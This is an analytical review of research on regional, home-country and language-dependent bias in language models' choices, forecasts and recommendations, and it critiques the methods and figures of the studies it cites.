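Place names are harder to swap than company names because a sentence that is true of one city may make no sense for another, so researchers have often asked models to choose between two places instead.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* introduced a test of this kind called FAZE. Its 100 prompts include a football final between equally talented teams from Spain and India, and a choice between an Israeli and a Mexican company for the friendlier workplace. The prompts shown in the paper ask for an answer in a single word. The researchers typed each prompt once into the chat interfaces of ten models between July and September 2024. They treated declining to choose, or calling the options equal, as the unbiased response:

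*FAZE score = 10 × (prompts − neutral answers) / prompts*

GPT-3.5's score of 9.5 means it chose an option in 95 of the 100 prompts. Llama 3 scored 7.8, GPT-4o 5.8, Mistral 7B 2.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5.

The score doesn't depend on which region the model chose. A model that always answered, picking Western and non-Western options equally often, would score 10, while one that declined 75 times and chose the Western option in the other 25 would score 2.5. FAZE therefore measures how often a model chooses without evidence, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether it favours a region. The researchers call it a screening measure. With only 100 prompts, the differences between the four lowest scores, which range from 2.5 to 3.2, could easily be due to chance.

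Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, to compare places, and recorded which one won. They sent it 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025. They wrote 311 comparisons, such as which place is safer or has better bread, and applied them to countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. They instructed the model to answer with only the name of a place and added, "You have to pick one."

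The model compared every pair of places twice, with the order reversed the second time. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. If the two answers differed, both places scored zero. With 197 countries and territories, a country's total could range from −196 to 196. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting questions such as where people are uglier or more stupid.

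The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that the model tended to choose the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "better", "smarter" or "more innovative", and ranked much of Africa and the Middle East near the bottom. France came first for bread, and Chad came last for smart people. Some results didn't follow wealth. Iran ranked first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria both did well for music. The researchers interpreted maps of the results and didn't calculate how closely the rankings followed income, so the strength of the overall pattern is unclear.

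The method can also turn a slight preference into a clear win. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1 instead of the usual 1. This raises the odds between two one-word answers to the tenth power. Suppose the model would normally choose France over Ghana 55% of the time. The odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and

*1.22<sup>10</sup> ≈ 7.4*

so at the lower temperature it would choose France about 88% of the time. If the order of the names made no difference, France would win both queries, and the full point, in about 78% of cases. The ranking then looks much the same whether the model's preference is slight or overwhelming.

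### Do forced answers predict ordinary advice?

Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) reports a ChatGPT spokesperson's objection that the study tested an older model and that prompts forcing a one-word choice, such as between France and Ghana, don't reflect typical use. Kerche and colleagues partly agree, writing that forcing a choice suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of a developer's attempts to reduce bias. They recommend open-ended questions for future work.

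They also defend the method by pointing out that companies build products on the same interface the researchers queried, so its answers do reach users. When they asked ChatGPT an ordinary question about the best country in the world, it gave a long and careful reply, but the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. This is a single answer, but in an older check, Manvi and colleagues collected 50 responses in which GPT-3.5 freely suggested countries, and these were consistent with the bias in its ratings.

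The best evidence for the objection comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a smaller version of the test on five other models, with 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two had factual answers, such as which has a higher life expectancy. The models answered each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before choosing.

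Changing the writing task significantly changed the models' choices in 37% of the comparisons between tasks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For Llama-3.3-70B, rewording the question without changing the task did so in only 10% of comparisons. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries varied by 1.9 places out of 15 across tasks on the subjective questions, and by 0.4 on the factual ones.

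All five models favoured richer countries more when the question stood alone than on average across the tasks. The Oxford and Kentucky researchers also asked standalone questions, so their method may produce unusually strong results for rich countries. On the subjective questions, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured poorer countries overall. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini, so their results don't contradict the findings for that model, but they show that other models don't necessarily share its preferences.

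Their test still ends in a forced choice, so it can't show what the models would recommend freely. Parikh's study of brands comes closer because it compared lists with single choices. The models usually listed the brand they named by default but picked it much less often when they had to choose one, so the forced choices alone would have been a poor guide to the lists.

Forced choices do predict behaviour in systems that have to make them. A program that books one hotel or approves one supplier can't reply that it depends on the user's taste. Elbouanani and colleagues similarly defend their classification tasks by noting that companies already use models to assess risk and compliance. To find out whether forced choices also predict what a model recommends in ordinary conversations about holidays, a researcher would need to test both kinds of question on the same model. They could make the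 model choose between every pair of 15 countries as holiday destinations, then ask it a few hundred travellers' open questions and count how often each country appeared. If countries' wins correlated strongly with their share of the open recommendations, that would justify using the easier forced test for that model and topic.

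## Whether models favour companies from their developer's country

*Home bias* means favouring entities from one's own country, which for a language model is usually the developer's country. The term comes from finance, where investors tend to hold more domestic shares than a well-diversified portfolio would contain. A Chinese company might do better with a Chinese model than with an American one, even if both models prefer Western companies overall.

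### Why three chatbots are too few

In ChoiceEval, DeepSeek gave American entities a smaller average lead over Asian ones than GPT-4o did. Rienecker and colleagues treat such differences as evidence about American AI development, but one Chinese and two American chatbots are too few to support that conclusion. If the developer's country had no effect and the three models were ranked at random, the Chinese one would still have the smallest lead for American entities a third of the time. The models also differ in training text, size and tuning, any of which could have caused the gap.

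Testing more models does not by itself show whether a developer's country causes differences in their answers. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese, five American and one European model about disputes between China and the United States. They scored the answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). All five Chinese models scored lower than all five American ones, a complete separation that a random order would produce only once in 126 times. The researchers still call this an association because they tested only one model per developer, so they could not separate the effect of nationality from those of model family, size and tuning. They recommend testing several models of different sizes from each developer. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 points for questions about Taiwan but only 0.38 for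 trade, so a model's political leanings may be a poor guide to which laptops it recommends.

Chinese models don't always lean towards China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like American people than like Chinese people. In the investment test by Zhi and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen-Plus invested heavily in Apple. In the UN tests by Choi and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B was one of the four models that overstated China's opposition. These results don't rule out home bias, since a Chinese model could favour American companies, but less than an American model does.

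### Forecasts for 4,978 Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the opposite of home bias. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, both released in 2025, on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They gave each model a company's name and stock ticker, and told it to act as a professional financial analyst and not to use current online data. Each model predicted the company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after the model's training data ended. It also wrote a short description of the company, and the researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. When they repeated the queries a week later, the correlation with the first answers was above 0.95 for both models.

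GPT-4.1's share price forecasts for Chinese companies were on average 2.4 RMB (Chinese yuan) higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the mean actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 RMB per share higher, or 68% of mean actual earnings. It also described the companies more positively. Cao and colleagues call this *foreign bias*, meaning that a model rates foreign companies more favourably than a model from those companies' own country does.

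GPT-4.1's higher forecasts were also less accurate, with price errors 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's. The published averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 RMB for GPT-4.1 and 19.6 RMB for DeepSeek, against an actual mean of 19.3 RMB. DeepSeek's forecasts were therefore almost right on average, although they were often far off for individual companies.

The accuracy result for earnings is harder to trust. GPT-4.1's errors were reportedly 1.81 RMB, or 67.8%, larger than DeepSeek's, which implies that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 RMB per share. But the two models' forecasts averaged 0.97 RMB and actual earnings about 0.59 RMB, so errors that large are hard to explain unless the researchers measured them on a different scale.

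Both models made forecasts for the same companies, so controlling for company size, profitability and other characteristics could hardly have changed the gap. Cao and colleagues stress that the gap persists after these controls, but the useful evidence about its cause comes from their other tests.

### Gaps in American news coverage

Cao and colleagues' main hypothesis is that GPT-4.1 lacked information about Chinese companies, especially bad news. In the slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper accounting and misleading disclosure. They found many negative articles on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, but only one generic article on Google News, which mentioned neither the letter nor the violations.

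For the whole sample, the researchers counted articles in major Chinese and American financial media from June 2022 to June 2024. The average company had 26.9 articles in the Chinese sources and 1.7 in the American ones. They then calculated each company's negative-news gap:

*gap = (Chinese negative articles − American negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + American negative articles)*

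A company with 15 negative articles in China and one in the United States has a gap of 14/16, or 0.875. A gap of 1 means that all the negative articles came from Chinese sources. The researchers calculated a positive-news gap in the same way.

As the negative-news gap rose from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's price forecasts went from 0.3 RMB above DeepSeek's to 3.0 RMB above. As the positive-news gap rose from 0 to 1, they went from 4.4 RMB above DeepSeek's to 0.7 RMB below.

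The direction can reverse because a model that lacks local news bases its forecasts on whatever other news it has. Suppose Chinese newspapers publish ten good and ten bad reports about each of two companies. American newspapers pick up eight good and two bad reports about the first, and two good and eight bad about the second. A model that learned only from the American newspapers would be too optimistic about the first company and too pessimistic about the second, even if it had no general bias for or against China. In the real sample, 54% of articles in the Chinese sources were negative, compared with 47% in the American sources, which is consistent with GPT-4.1's higher average forecasts.

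Cao and colleagues write that the earnings forecasts also reverse, but by their own figures, GPT-4.1's earnings forecasts are still about 0.30 RMB higher than DeepSeek's when the positive-news gap is 1. Only the price forecasts reverse, and the researchers don't test whether the resulting difference of −0.7 RMB is statistically significant.

News gaps may also be a proxy for company size. Companies that American journalists ignore tend to be small, and GPT-4.1 might overrate small companies for reasons unrelated to news coverage. The regression adjusts for the effect of size on forecasts in general, but it doesn't let the difference between the two models' forecasts vary with size.

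The test of companies that are also listed on an American exchange has a similar weakness. These companies publish more in English and attract more American coverage. GPT-4.1's lead was 31% smaller for them in price forecasts and 55% smaller in earnings forecasts. However, several of the largest state-owned Chinese companies left the New York Stock Exchange in 2022 and 2023, so the result may depend on a handful of companies that are unusual in many ways besides their news coverage.

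### Adding the missing news

The most direct test was an experiment in which Cao and colleagues prompted both models with the same summaries of all the available Chinese news about a company and asked for new forecasts. The table compares the results with those of their other tests. Each figure is GPT-4.1's average forecast minus DeepSeek's, except where another model is named.

| Test | Share price | Earnings per share |
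|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, ordinary prompt | +2.42 | +0.40 |
| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Invented companies with Chinese-sounding names | −0.23 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| US companies | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| Web search switched on | +0.53 | +0.10 |
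| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 |
| Forecast for 12 months ahead | +1.85 | +0.32 |

GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by 3.2 RMB on average when the news was added, and the gap between the models was no longer significant. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with news coverage, because the companies and models stayed the same, so the change in the prompt must have caused the change in the forecasts.

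The effect of adding the news to the prompt doesn't prove that the news was absent from GPT-4.1's training text. Cao and colleagues argue that if the model had already seen the news but stored it weakly, adding it to the prompt would have closed the gap only partly. But a detailed article in the prompt may well completely override weakly stored information. Bad news might also lower a forecast even if the model had already learned it in training, because the prompt draws attention to it. Repeating the experiment with articles that GPT-4.1 can already recall in detail would be a useful control.

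DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, with price forecasts moving by an average of 0.002 RMB, which the researchers take as a sign that it already had the information. Even if it did, it is surprising that so much extra text had so little effect, so this part of the experiment especially needs repeating. The results for the descriptions also contain an error. GPT-4.1's original lead in tone was 0.11 and the news reportedly lowered it by 0.40, which should leave −0.28, but the paper gives +0.01. The price and earnings figures are consistent.

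The remaining gap in price forecasts is −0.80 RMB, with a 95% interval from roughly −2.3 to +0.7. The news clearly removed GPT-4.1's optimism, but may have made its forecasts somewhat more pessimistic than DeepSeek's.

### Invented companies and American companies

Tuning could also have caused the gap, for example if OpenAI had unintentionally trained GPT-4.1 to write positively about anything Chinese. To test this, the researchers replaced the names of 100 real companies with invented Chinese-sounding names that neither model could know anything about. The two models' forecasts then didn't differ significantly. The sample is small, but the 95% interval for the price gap, from about −0.8 to +0.3 RMB, excludes the 2.4 RMB gap found for real companies. A Chinese-sounding name alone therefore doesn't explain the optimism.

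For 5,844 American companies, where DeepSeek is the foreign model, the gap was also close to zero. Cao and colleagues suggest that both models had plenty of English-language news about these companies, while only DeepSeek had good coverage of Chinese ones. They also mention allegations that DeepSeek was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which would have given it some of the information in OpenAI's models. On this account, foreign bias depends on which model lacks information, so it may appear in only one direction.

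The price gap shrank by 78% when the models could search the web. This seems to support the same explanation, but looking up the actual share price would have shrunk the gap whatever its original cause. Both models came out after 31 December 2024, so they could have found that price unless the researchers blocked recent pages.

### Unknown companies in open recommendations

Missing news about Chinese companies may have a different effect on recommendations. In the forecasting experiment, the prompt always named the company, so a model trained without news of a scandal could be too positive about it and forecast too high a price. When a user asks an open question, the model may not recommend the company at all if its training text contained little news about it.

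Two other studies fit this idea. Chu and Hou found that models always preferred real brands to equally good invented ones, in both English and Chinese. Huang, Situ and Ye (2026), in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, put questions in English to three Chinese and three American models. On the 32 questions used for Zhizibianjie, a Chinese collaboration platform, the Chinese models mentioned it 65.6% of the time and the American models never did. All three researchers work for the consultancy behind Zhizibianjie. The consultancy also advises companies on appearing in AI answers, so the researchers have a commercial interest in the result.

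Across all 30 brands in one study, Chinese models had a mention rate of 88.9% and American models 58.3%. This gap can't establish home bias, because a model that names more brands of every nationality would also have a higher rate.

Repeating the news experiment with recommendations would be difficult, because an article about a company also puts the company's name in the prompt. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the news, a researcher could include only the names of several companies in one prompt, and the names plus recent news in another. Bad news might make the model recommend fewer of those companies.

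### Zhang's objections

Bohui Zhang (2026), in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the evidence convincing overall but questioned the comparison with home bias. Studies of home bias usually compare how one investor treats domestic and foreign assets. Cao and colleagues instead compare how two models treat the same foreign assets. Zhang proposes taking one model at a time and testing whether its forecasts are higher for foreign companies:

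*forecast = a + b × foreign + company characteristics + error*

Here "foreign" is 1 for a company outside the developer's country and 0 for a domestic one. A positive *b* would indicate a foreign bias in the usual sense, and a negative *b* would indicate a home bias. The researchers could run this test because they already have forecasts for Chinese and American companies from both models. They would need to replace the raw forecasts with percentage errors, since prices in yuan and dollars aren't comparable and foreign companies might have higher share prices.

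Zhang also doubts whether the forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. DeepSeek's average price error works out at 8.83 RMB, or 42.5% of the average forecast, and GPT-4.1's was larger. This inaccuracy matters for investors but less for studying bias, because large errors in both directions can still hide a consistent lean in one.

The study is also limited to one pair of models and one forecast date. The date particularly affects the accuracy result. Chinese share indices rose by 13% to 18% in the second half of 2024, which should have helped GPT-4.1, the more optimistic model, but its forecasts were still too high on average. If prices had risen by another 15%, its average forecast would have been more accurate than DeepSeek's.

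Zhang suggests that ChatGPT may be less well calibrated for Chinese companies because it has fewer Chinese users. The results for invented companies are evidence against a general optimism of this kind, though the explanation could still hold for real companies. Zhang also asks whether GPT-4.1 has the advantage for some Chinese companies, such as those under American sanctions or investigation. If American sources cover these companies' problems better than Chinese sources do, then DeepSeek should be the more optimistic model if the missing-news explanation is right. Checking this would be a good test of the explanation, because the reversal is predicted before anyone has looked at the results.

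The gap may not be unique to language models. Zhang cites research in 32 countries that found analysts living in a country forecast its companies' earnings more accurately than analysts elsewhere. Cao and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, US-based analysts' optimism about Chinese companies rose by about 0.4% of the share price relative to that of analysts in China. They don't know which analysts used AI and call this evidence only suggestive.

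### A regression that isolates home bias

A test for home bias might ask an American and a Chinese model to rate companies from both countries out of 10. The test has to allow for the possibility that some companies are better than others and that some models give higher scores overall.

| Model | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Chinese model | 6.5 | 5.5 |

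Both models rate the American companies higher, the American model by 2 points and the Chinese model by 1, perhaps because those companies are better. The models' combined home bias is the difference between these gaps, 1 point. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effects of company quality and of how high each model's scores generally are. As with the log count ratios for weekend cities, the result doesn't show which model is biased.

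An outside benchmark can separate the two. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models answer a survey about press freedom in 180 countries and compared their scores with those of human experts. The models came from the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. The regression was

*score = α × home + β × model + γ × (home × model) + country effect + error*

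"Home" is 1 for the developer's country, and "model" is 1 for a score from the language model and 0 for one from the experts. The country effect captures what the raters agree on about each country, and β measures how much higher or lower the model's scores are than the experts' in general. The home bias is γ, the extra points that the model gives its home country. If a model scores other countries 10 points below the experts on average and its home country 2 points below, γ is 8, even though the model still scores its home country lower than the experts do.

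Loaiza and colleagues report that five of the six models had a home bias. On a 100-point scale, the bias towards the United States was 8.1 points for GPT-4 and 9.5 for Gemini, and the bias towards China was 11.5 for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen. These figures are unreliable, because a table in the paper's appendix gives 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.5 for Gemini and 26.5 for DeepSeek. The result for Mistral, the French model, is positive in one part of the paper and negative in another.

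Each of these estimates also depends on a single home country. A model may rate a few countries unusually well for reasons unrelated to its developer. Qwen, for example, also favoured the United States in one of the study's checks. To test for this, a researcher could calculate γ for every country as if it were the model's home and see whether the real home stands out from the other 179.

DeepSeek's favourable answers about press freedom in China and GPT-4.1's optimistic answers about Chinese companies could both result from training text that contains too little criticism of China. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments suppress reports of censorship, which leaves too little criticism of those countries in the training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that state-controlled media can shape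 models' answers through the training text. A model trained more on Chinese sources would then lack bad news about China's press, which would look like home bias, while a model trained mostly on American sources would lack bad news about China's companies, which would look like foreign bias.

For recommendations, the score in the regression could be the logarithm of the number of slots each model gives each company, with a separate effect for each company and for each model. The company effects would cancel differences in fame and market share that influence all the models equally, so the researcher wouldn't need sales data. The study would need several developers in each country and several models from each developer. It would also need a list of companies compiled in advance, so that companies no model recommends are still counted.

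## How prompt language and user location change recommendations

The same model may also favour different countries for different users. Most people who ask a question in Japanese are in Japan, so comparing Japanese users with American ones can't show whether a model is responding to language or location. To separate the two, researchers have to ask in each language from each location. Kerche and colleagues did this in their study of news searches, with four kinds of user. Locals and tourists both write from inside the country, locals in the local language and tourists in a foreign one. Diaspora members and foreigners both write from abroad, diaspora members in the local language and foreigners in a foreign one. Comparing locals with tourists isolates the effect of language, and comparing locals with diaspora members isolates the effect of location.

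### How a model learns where the user is

A *stated location* is information about where the user is, given in the question, in a hidden user profile or in a field that an app sends with the question. The nationalities given for the simulated students don't count, because nationality doesn't show where someone is. A *network address* shows roughly where the user's internet connection is, though some systems ignore it. Without either, a model may still guess the user's location from clues such as the language of the question, and this guess is an *inferred location*.

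Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found evidence that a model giving medical advice guesses the user's location from the language of the prompt. Wong described a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Wong had the Japanese prompt translated into English, the rate was 37%, so the wording of the symptoms can't explain the gap. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the English rate to 7%, and placing the patient in the United States raised the Japanese rate to 47%.

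Language still had an effect when the prompt stated the location. When the patient was said to be in the United States, the model recommended the emergency room in 97% of the Chinese-language runs and 40% of the English-language ones. If language mattered only as a clue to location, those rates should have been about equal. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms.

### Scoring universities and cities in six languages

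*7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of prompt language, using prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German that didn't state the user's location. It used versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the first half of 2024, which are all now out of date. The models acted as advisers on universities, short trips and moving to a new city, and scored three options at a time out of 10.

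A university's score may depend on the others in its set, so the researchers kept two universities fixed, one from an English-speaking country and one from elsewhere, and changed only the third. Tsinghua and Heidelberg, for example, might each appear beside Stanford and the University of Tokyo. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua, in Beijing, 7 points when prompted in English and 10 when prompted in Chinese.

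The study compared the scores in each language with the scores overall using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For example, if half of all scores are 8 and half are 9, but every score in Korean is 9, the JSD for Korean is greater than zero.

| Score | All languages (P) | Korean (Q) | Average of the two (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
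| 9 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The first step is to measure how far P and Q each are from M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

*KL(P, M) = Σ p log<sub>2</sub>(p / m) = 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.50 / 0.25) + 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.50 / 0.75) = 0.21*

*KL(Q, M) = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / 0.75) = 0.42*

The JSD is the average of these, 0.31. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no scores.

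The JSD doesn't show which country benefits. It would also be 0.31 if every Korean score were 8. If a model gave Tsinghua 10 and Stanford 7 in Chinese, and the reverse in English, the two score distributions would be identical and the JSD would be zero. Liu and colleagues found average values of 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the model and task. GPT-4 had the lowest value for English in all three tasks, but the highest average across languages for relocation.

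The researchers also calculated a more useful measure for this purpose, each country's average score in its own language minus its average score across all languages. The table shows this difference for universities when the models explained their reasoning.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
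| France | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| United States | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

These figures slightly understate the gap because the overall average includes the country's own language. If all six languages count equally, GPT-3.5 scored Chinese universities 0.82 points higher in Chinese than in the other five languages, so the three-point gap for Tsinghua is an extreme case.

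The figures for single countries are unstable. When GPT-3.5 gave scores without reasoning, its gap for China fell from 0.68 to 0.19. GPT-4's gap for South Korea rose from 0.33 to more than 0.7 when the prompt gave the student's gender, whether male or female. The average over the five non-English-speaking countries is more consistent, at 0.31 to 0.46 with reasoning and 0.24 to 0.29 without.

These results don't show why the scores changed. A Chinese prompt may raise a model's rating of Tsinghua's quality, or it may lead the model to infer that the student lives in China, where Tsinghua is a more practical choice. Adding "I live in Canada" to the prompt in every language would help separate these explanations.

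### Supplying a location that the question doesn't need

In their hidden-profile experiment, Col and Chan varied the user's location instead, using 100 requests unrelated to place for each of 193 countries. They supplied the location in a profile placed before the request, in the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), or in both. The table shows how often each model mentioned the user's country.

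| Model | Profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

No model's rate was above 0.04% without a location. When given a location, Qwen3-8B answered a request for a metaphor about time by comparing time to a tide in Kiribati. The 22.3% figure for Llama is doubtful, because the paper reports 1,714 mentions for the profile, which would be 8.9% of 19,300 answers.

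The system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which might itself encourage local detail. But when the researchers set the location to "Unknown" and kept the rest of the system prompt, Llama's rate was only 2.2%, so the country's name must account for most of the increase. The effect was strongest for Oceania in all five models, and weakest or second-weakest for Asia.

These rates show that the size of the effect depends on where the developer puts the location, but they measure mentions of a country, not recommendations of its companies.

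### Why the name-swap test found something different

In the name-swap test by Elbouanani and colleagues, the preference for Western entities persisted in Chinese and Russian, but scores deviated less from zero (0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian, against 0.203 in English). Chinese and Russian entities did slightly worse in their own languages than in English, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite for universities.

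Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a model can favour a local university more in Chinese than in English and still prefer a Western one in both. For example, it could give Stanford 9.5 in both languages, and Tsinghua 7 in English and 9 in Chinese. But this can't explain why Chinese entities did worse in one study and better in the other.

The difference in task is a plausible explanation. An adviser has a reason to consider where the student lives, while the name-swap test has no user whose home could matter. Wong's experiment included both kinds of task, and language changed Gemini's advice much more than its assessment. Gemini rated symptom severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but its rate of emergency-room recommendations ranged from 0% to 30%.

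The two studies also used different models and different kinds of entity, so the difference in task may not fully explain the difference in results. A direct test would have one model do both tasks in both languages, classifying sentences about a set of universities and scoring the same universities for a student. If the local advantage appeared only in the scores, and disappeared once the student's location was stated, the model would probably be inferring the location from the language.

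### Measurements on live assistants

Assistants that search the web can also respond to location by looking for local pages. The strongest evidence comes from *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), an academic study that collected 31,200 answers from small OpenAI and Google models. It put 300 English questions to the models through developer interfaces, and asked everything twice to measure how much answers vary when nothing changes.

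ChatGPT's recommendations changed with the stated location but not with the network address. For questions about something nearby, answers to two identical requests shared 23% of the recommended names, while answers to requests with different stated locations shared 4%. Gemini's recommendations depended on the country of the network, not on stated coordinates. Asked which store had the cheapest groceries, it named No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics from a Canadian connection, and Aldi, Lidl and Tesco from a British one. A foreign internet address, like the Swedish one that Rienecker and colleagues used, may therefore affect one assistant's recommendations and not another's.

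For questions where place shouldn't matter, such as the best robot vacuum, ChatGPT's recommendations hardly changed with location and Gemini's changed slightly. When ChatGPT wasn't given a location, it asked for one in response to 63% of the "near me" questions. When it did search, its sources were more like the ones it used for American cities than the ones it used for other countries.

Chen and Koudas asked only in English. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) varied both language and network address on the public ChatGPT website in August 2026 and found that the address did affect the answers. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of this kind, and the sample is small, with six runs for each combination. The table shows how many of the six runs named the leading local supplier of accounting software for freelancers, and how many named any global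 supplier.

| Connection | Language | Leading local supplier | Any global supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | Lexware, 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | Turkish | Lexware, 5 | Not reported |
| Berlin | English | Lexware, 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken, 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | Fiken, 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt, 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | None | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva, 6 | 1 |
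| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva, 4 | 6 |
| Tallinn | English | None | 6 |

Prompt language and user location had separate effects. Questions asked in Turkish from Berlin mostly got German suppliers, so where the user connected from largely determined which country the suppliers came from. Asking in English made local suppliers rarer in every location. Not all of the "global" suppliers were American; FreshBooks is Canadian and Xero is from New Zealand.

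For project management software, ChatGPT named no local supplier in any language, although some exist. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software is different because it depends on national tax law. This explanation is still a guess because there was only one question for each type of software.

*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), a larger study by the same author, covers 66 European brands, 12 languages and three models with web search. Its buying questions asked for the leading companies in a named market, so the models didn't have to guess the country. Asking in a brand's home language instead of English raised the share of answers naming the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and 15 for multinationals. Translation may account for some of this. Lietuvos paštas, one of the local brands, is called Lithuania Post in English, and searching the answers for the original name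 alone would miss it.

Two smaller commercial tests also found that prompt language affects recommendations. *Ask AI in the local language, get different brands* (Goyal, 2026) compared about 650 answers to ten questions about coffee, collected on 4 October 2026 in Germany, France, Japan and Brazil. Goyal founded Stellarcast, which sells audits of how brands appear in AI answers. For Perplexity in Germany, German and English answers typically had 11% of their brands in common, compared with 74% when the question was repeated in the same language. For ChatGPT, the figures were much closer, at 21% and 28%. The test didn't record where the brands came from, so it can't show how much of the change favoured local ones.

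*同じ質問でも言語を変えるとAIの引用元が変わった* (日高, 2026), a test by the Japanese marketing company MenuMenu, examined the sources cited in 180 answers from OpenAI's developer interface. Switching between Japanese and English changed the sources more than ordinary variation would, but switching the stated location between Japan and the United States had no clear effect. The questions were about Japanese products such as sake and rice cookers, for which the user's location may matter little.

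Zha and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern in health searches in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*. They kept the country fixed and changed the language of questions to Google. For Japan, the share of local sources in Google's AI summaries rose from 16.6% in English to 57.5% in Japanese. For South Korea, it rose from 2.7% in English to 36.4% in Korean.

### Useful service or bias?

A shift towards local entities is useful when the right answer depends on where the user is. A freelancer in Istanbul has to follow Turkish tax rules whatever language they write in, so the English answers that named no Turkish software were poor. Two of the six English answers for Tallinn said that Estonian tax and invoicing rules favoured a local product, but recommended only foreign ones. By contrast, there is little reason for a robot vacuum recommendation to change with the user's city.

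Language is a reasonable clue to location for many people, but it can be misleading for migrants, tourists and anyone who prefers to write in English. In Wong's example, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco may get advice suited to India. The Turkish questions from Berlin show that an assistant can avoid this mistake when it has better information about the user's location, and when it lacks that information, it can ask the user.

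It also matters whether the shift concerns suitability or quality. Tsinghua may suit a student in China better than one in Canada, but the quality of its teaching doesn't depend on the language of the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked for one overall score, which mixes the two. Separate scores would show whether a model rates the university's quality differently or only its suitability for the student.

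Some changes in recommendations rest on assumptions about the user's tastes. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) had models choose restaurants from fixed lists balanced by cuisine. Writing the request in Indian English, or mixing languages within it, changed the types of restaurant that some models chose. Someone who writes in Indian English may want any kind of food, so changing the recommendations on this basis is harder to defend than recommending a nearby credit union.

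Localisation can be uneven between countries. In Żatuchin's accounting test, English speakers in Berlin got the leading local supplier in three of six runs, while those in Istanbul and Tallinn never did. Six runs are too few to establish a difference between countries, but if a larger sample confirmed it, users in Turkey and Estonia would be getting worse service and their local companies would be losing customers to foreign ones.
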